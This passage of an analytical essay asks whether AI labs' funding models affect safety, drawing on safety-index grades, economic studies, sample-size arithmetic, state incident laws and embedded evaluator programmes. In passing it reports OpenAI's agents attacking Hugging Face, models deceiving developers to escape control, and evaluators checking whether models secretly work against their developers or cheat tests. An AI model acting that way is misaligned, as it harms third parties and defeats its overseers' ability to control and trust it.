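Changes to the panel may have added to the noise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after the winter edition, and Robert Trager joined. Newman and Trager both specialise in governance, so Trager may well have replaced Newman as a grader in that domain. Replacing one reviewer could move a company from a passing grade to a failing one. If three reviewers each give a company a D for governance, the average is 1.0, which is a D. If a newcomer replaces one of them and gives an F, the average drops to 0.67, which is an F.

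Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of whistleblower retaliation. Such a company could easily move up or down a grade without changing its practices.

xAI's case shows that a grade can also respond to old news. The company gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, but this became public only in August 2025, and its governance grade fell from a C- to a D in the next edition. If the news caused the fall, the change in the grade came more than a year after the change in the company. Anyone matching scores to funding events by date could easily link a late reaction like this to the wrong event.

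Meta's funding didn't change either, since its advertising business paid for its AI unit in both editions. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. The change in rank exaggerates the improvement, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.10 and Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

The rise in Meta's score is more meaningful. Reviewers noticed a shift in its attitude to AI risk after a change of leadership, and Meta had published a more detailed framework. It also answered the survey after not doing so in the winter, while xAI stopped answering. Meta's owner stayed the same, but its score rose 0.44 points relative to the other seven companies, slightly more than xAI's fell with the SpaceX deal.

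### Companies that sold shares to the public

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, between the two latest editions. Its score fell from 1.12 to 0.88, but it lost only 0.09 points relative to the other seven companies. Its grade for Current Harms rose from a D to a C-. Reviewers may not have considered the listing, because the institute's evidence lists Z.ai's structure only as "For-profit company".

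xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had the three largest falls between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and all three had funding news in the first half of 2026. Three companies picked at random from the eight would be the three largest fallers only once in 56 tries. However, this is a pattern found after looking at the scores, and the three events have little in common. xAI got a parent company, Z.ai got public shareholders, and DeepSeek's new money came too late to matter. Neither version of the funding-model hypothesis predicts that all of these would lower a score. All three companies were also outside the top three, where scores have moved around more since Summer 2025.

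SpaceX's listing came too late to affect the July grades. Its shares began trading on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026), nine days after the Index team stopped collecting evidence.

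## What data could test whether funding affects safety?

A proper test would need outcomes that outsiders record, such as accidents or deaths, instead of a panel's opinion of company documents. It would also need far more than nine companies, and funding that changes for reasons unrelated to a company's attitude to safety. Economists have found data with some or all of these features for airlines, workplaces and nursing homes. AI developers have started to let outside assessors in, but so far mainly at two independent labs, which helps little in comparing funding models.

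### Airlines, workplaces and nursing homes

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their earlier operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and more minor incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines.

Rose's big advantage was the accident record, which an airline can't improve by writing a better safety policy. She could also compare the number of accidents with the number of flights. AI has no equivalent data. Even a complete list of incidents at OpenAI and Mistral would be hard to interpret without knowing how many hours each company's agents had run.

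The study provides weaker evidence about cause. Using earlier profits accounts for the possibility that a crash reduces profits by driving customers away. But bad managers could both lose money and neglect maintenance, much as an AI lab's founders could affect both its funding and its safety practice.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried to get around this problem by studying changes in companies' funds that had outside causes. They matched companies' accounts to injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after its cash flow fell, and dropped after it received extra cash.

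One source of extra cash in the study was a 2004 tax law that briefly let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of about 5% instead of up to 35%. Congress didn't pass the law to reward safe factories, so a fall in injuries afterwards is better evidence that money itself affects safety. The evidence is still imperfect because companies with large foreign profits differ from others in many ways. Employers also fill in the injury records themselves, though they have to use a standard form and definitions.

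The nursing home study is the closest to the question of who owns an AI lab. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. The data covered about 18,000 American homes, including more than 1,600 that private equity firms had bought, so the researchers could compare the same homes before and after a sale. This removes the effect of anything about a home that stays constant.

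The researchers also had to account for private equity homes tending to take healthier patients, which made their death rates look better. Patients usually pick a home nearby, so the researchers estimated the effect of ownership using how much closer each patient lived to a private equity home than to any other kind. Among patients whose choice depended on distance, private equity ownership raised short-term deaths by 11%. Nurse staffing also fell, which could help explain the increase.

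AI ratings include nothing comparable. The only clear purchase of a rated company since the Index began was SpaceX's purchase of xAI, which SpaceX's chief executive already ran.

The three studies also suggest that the funding-model hypothesis combines two questions, whether a lab's finances affect safety and whether its owner does. Rose's study and Cohn and Wardlaw's study were of companies short of money, while Gupta and colleagues studied a change of owner. A rich parent company could give a lab more money for testing but also put more pressure on it to release products. If those effects cancelled out, the two groups of AI developers would have similar average scores even though funding mattered a lot. A better study would measure the effects separately, for example by recording how many months of spending a lab's cash would cover and who can overrule its safety staff.

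### How many developers would a test need?

To detect a gap of half a grade point in the Index, a study would need about 45 independent labs and 45 divisions. The standard formula for the number of developers in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here *d* is the gap to detect and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*, at 80%. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's nine Summer 2026 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85.

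| Gap between the groups | Developers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 12 |
| 0.5 points | 45 |
| 0.2 points | About 280 |

The last row is the most relevant to the Summer 2026 results, where the gap between the groups is under 0.2 points whichever way xAI is counted. A comparison of nine companies would have 80% power to detect only a gap of at least about 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's and xAI's scores.

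There aren't 90 developers at the frontier, and there probably never will be, because training the most capable models costs too much. SaferAI found only twelve companies with a safety framework to rate. A researcher could reach 90 by adding companies that build weaker models, but those models pose less danger, so the study would mostly cover companies whose safety practices matter less. Developers also watch and copy one another, so 90 of them would provide less information than 90 unrelated companies.

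More careful grading wouldn't greatly reduce the number of developers needed either. Scores in the last two editions have a correlation of 0.96, so most of the spread seems to come from lasting differences between companies. If the other 4% of the variation were noise and the institute removed it all, the test would still need 43 developers per group instead of 45. And if the scores favour companies that publish more, adding companies would give a more precise measure of that bias without removing it.

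Following the same companies over time is more promising. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the changes in the eight companies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.26. With that figure, the formula gives five developers whose funding changed and five whose funding didn't, or about six of each with a correction for very small samples. A company's usual openness would also matter less, as long as it didn't change at the same time as its funding, as xAI's did when it stopped answering the survey.

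Six changes in funding might be available to study within a few years, but many would be unsuitable because the company's own aims influenced the change. For example, Sam Altman gave safety work as one reason for OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026, and the aims of DeepMind's founders shaped its sale to Google.

A stock market slump would be much more useful. Suppose investors suddenly stopped funding AI companies, while advertising continued to pay for Google DeepMind and Meta. If independent labs then cut their safety testing and those two divisions didn't, that would be fairly good evidence for the version of the hypothesis in which divisions have better safety practices. A court ruling that broke up Google's advertising business could test the hypothesis in the other direction.

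Researchers could use such an event only if they had good measurements of each company from before it happened. They would want to know how long the company tests each model, how often safety staff object to a release, and how often executives overrule them. Another ranking of the same nine companies wouldn't provide any of this, so detailed, repeated measurement of a few companies is more useful.

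### Incident reports and state audits

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to creating an airline-style accident record for AI. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. One aim is to produce evidence for later policy.

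SB 53 didn't cover the first big incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The likely reason is how the law defines an incident. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. An airline regulator with a similar rule would learn about crashes but not near misses, which are far more common and so more useful for comparing companies.

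*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi also wants California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

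Even a broader definition wouldn't be enough for a study of funding, because researchers couldn't link incidents to companies and so couldn't sort them by funding model. SB 53 as passed keeps individual incident reports out of public records, and the state's yearly summary, due from 2027, combines them and leaves out names. California could fix this fairly easily by publishing separate counts for independent labs and divisions, although with so few companies, readers might guess who was responsible.

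The law requires incident reports from developers under both funding models, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have to publish a safety framework. Google DeepMind would pass that threshold through Alphabet even if it earned nothing itself, while an independent start-up with an equally capable model might not. A study of the frameworks California requires would therefore include every division but could miss the smallest independent labs. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

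American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares AI laws in Illinois, California and New York, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, which California's law doesn't. An auditor could check whether a company runs the tests it promised in its safety framework, which a rating based on the framework can't do. The Illinois audits could be the best state source for comparing companies by funding, because they would apply to large developers whoever owns them, but that depends on how much of each audit is public. If companies can remove trade secrets, as they can in California, the public might see only a short verdict on each named company, though even that would be useful.

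### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires. In October 2026 it gave six researchers from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

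This could reveal much of what ratings miss, including unpublished safety work and incidents that never reached the press. But "narrow" categories can cover a lot. In the first big test of the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research explained most of the speed-up.

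A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material could help other developers move faster. He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this reasoning added to concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

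Competitive pressure is one way funding might affect safety, so the redactions matter for research on funding. When a lab removes information that would help its rivals, it may also remove evidence of how hard it is competing with them.

OpenAI's programme involves more organisations but gives them less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ:

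| Assessor | What it is looking at |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

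Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under Apollo's redaction terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

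Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists several limits on the project. It lasts six weeks, and OpenAI had to approve the staff who take part. Transluce's staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results for such models. OpenAI can also request redactions, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and plans to report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

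Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program doesn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics have the better case on whether the access matches Altman's promise, since Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

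Anthropic and OpenAI are both independent, so these programmes could easily distort a comparison of labs by funding. If METR finds ten serious problems at Anthropic and nobody looks inside Meta, Anthropic will appear less safe only because someone looked. Rose didn't have this problem because accident reporting applied to all the airlines she studied. The different terms also make Anthropic and OpenAI hard to compare with each other.

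Another complication is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Pooled funding would also make it easier to send the same evaluators to every developer.

### The end-of-year deadline for auditors

The White House's plan covers both funding models much more evenly. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories are two independent labs, three Big Tech companies and xAI, whose classification is disputed. The plan leaves out Mistral and the Chinese developers, so it can't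 help separate the effect of funding from the effect of country, but it would allow a comparison among American companies.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. These commitments are voluntary. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and none of the dated commitments includes publishing the findings. Each company may therefore be able to decide what its auditor examines and what the public learns.

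The auditors would be far more useful to researchers if they all answered the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a partial model. The METR team assessed companies rather than single models, asked whether AI agents inside them could start operating without human permission, and designed the exercise to be repeatable. A serious weakness is that the participating companies had to approve what METR disclosed. If yearly audits of the six signatories used the same questions and redaction rules, they could show which companies cut back on safety when they ran short of money, though six companies would still be far too few to compare group averages.
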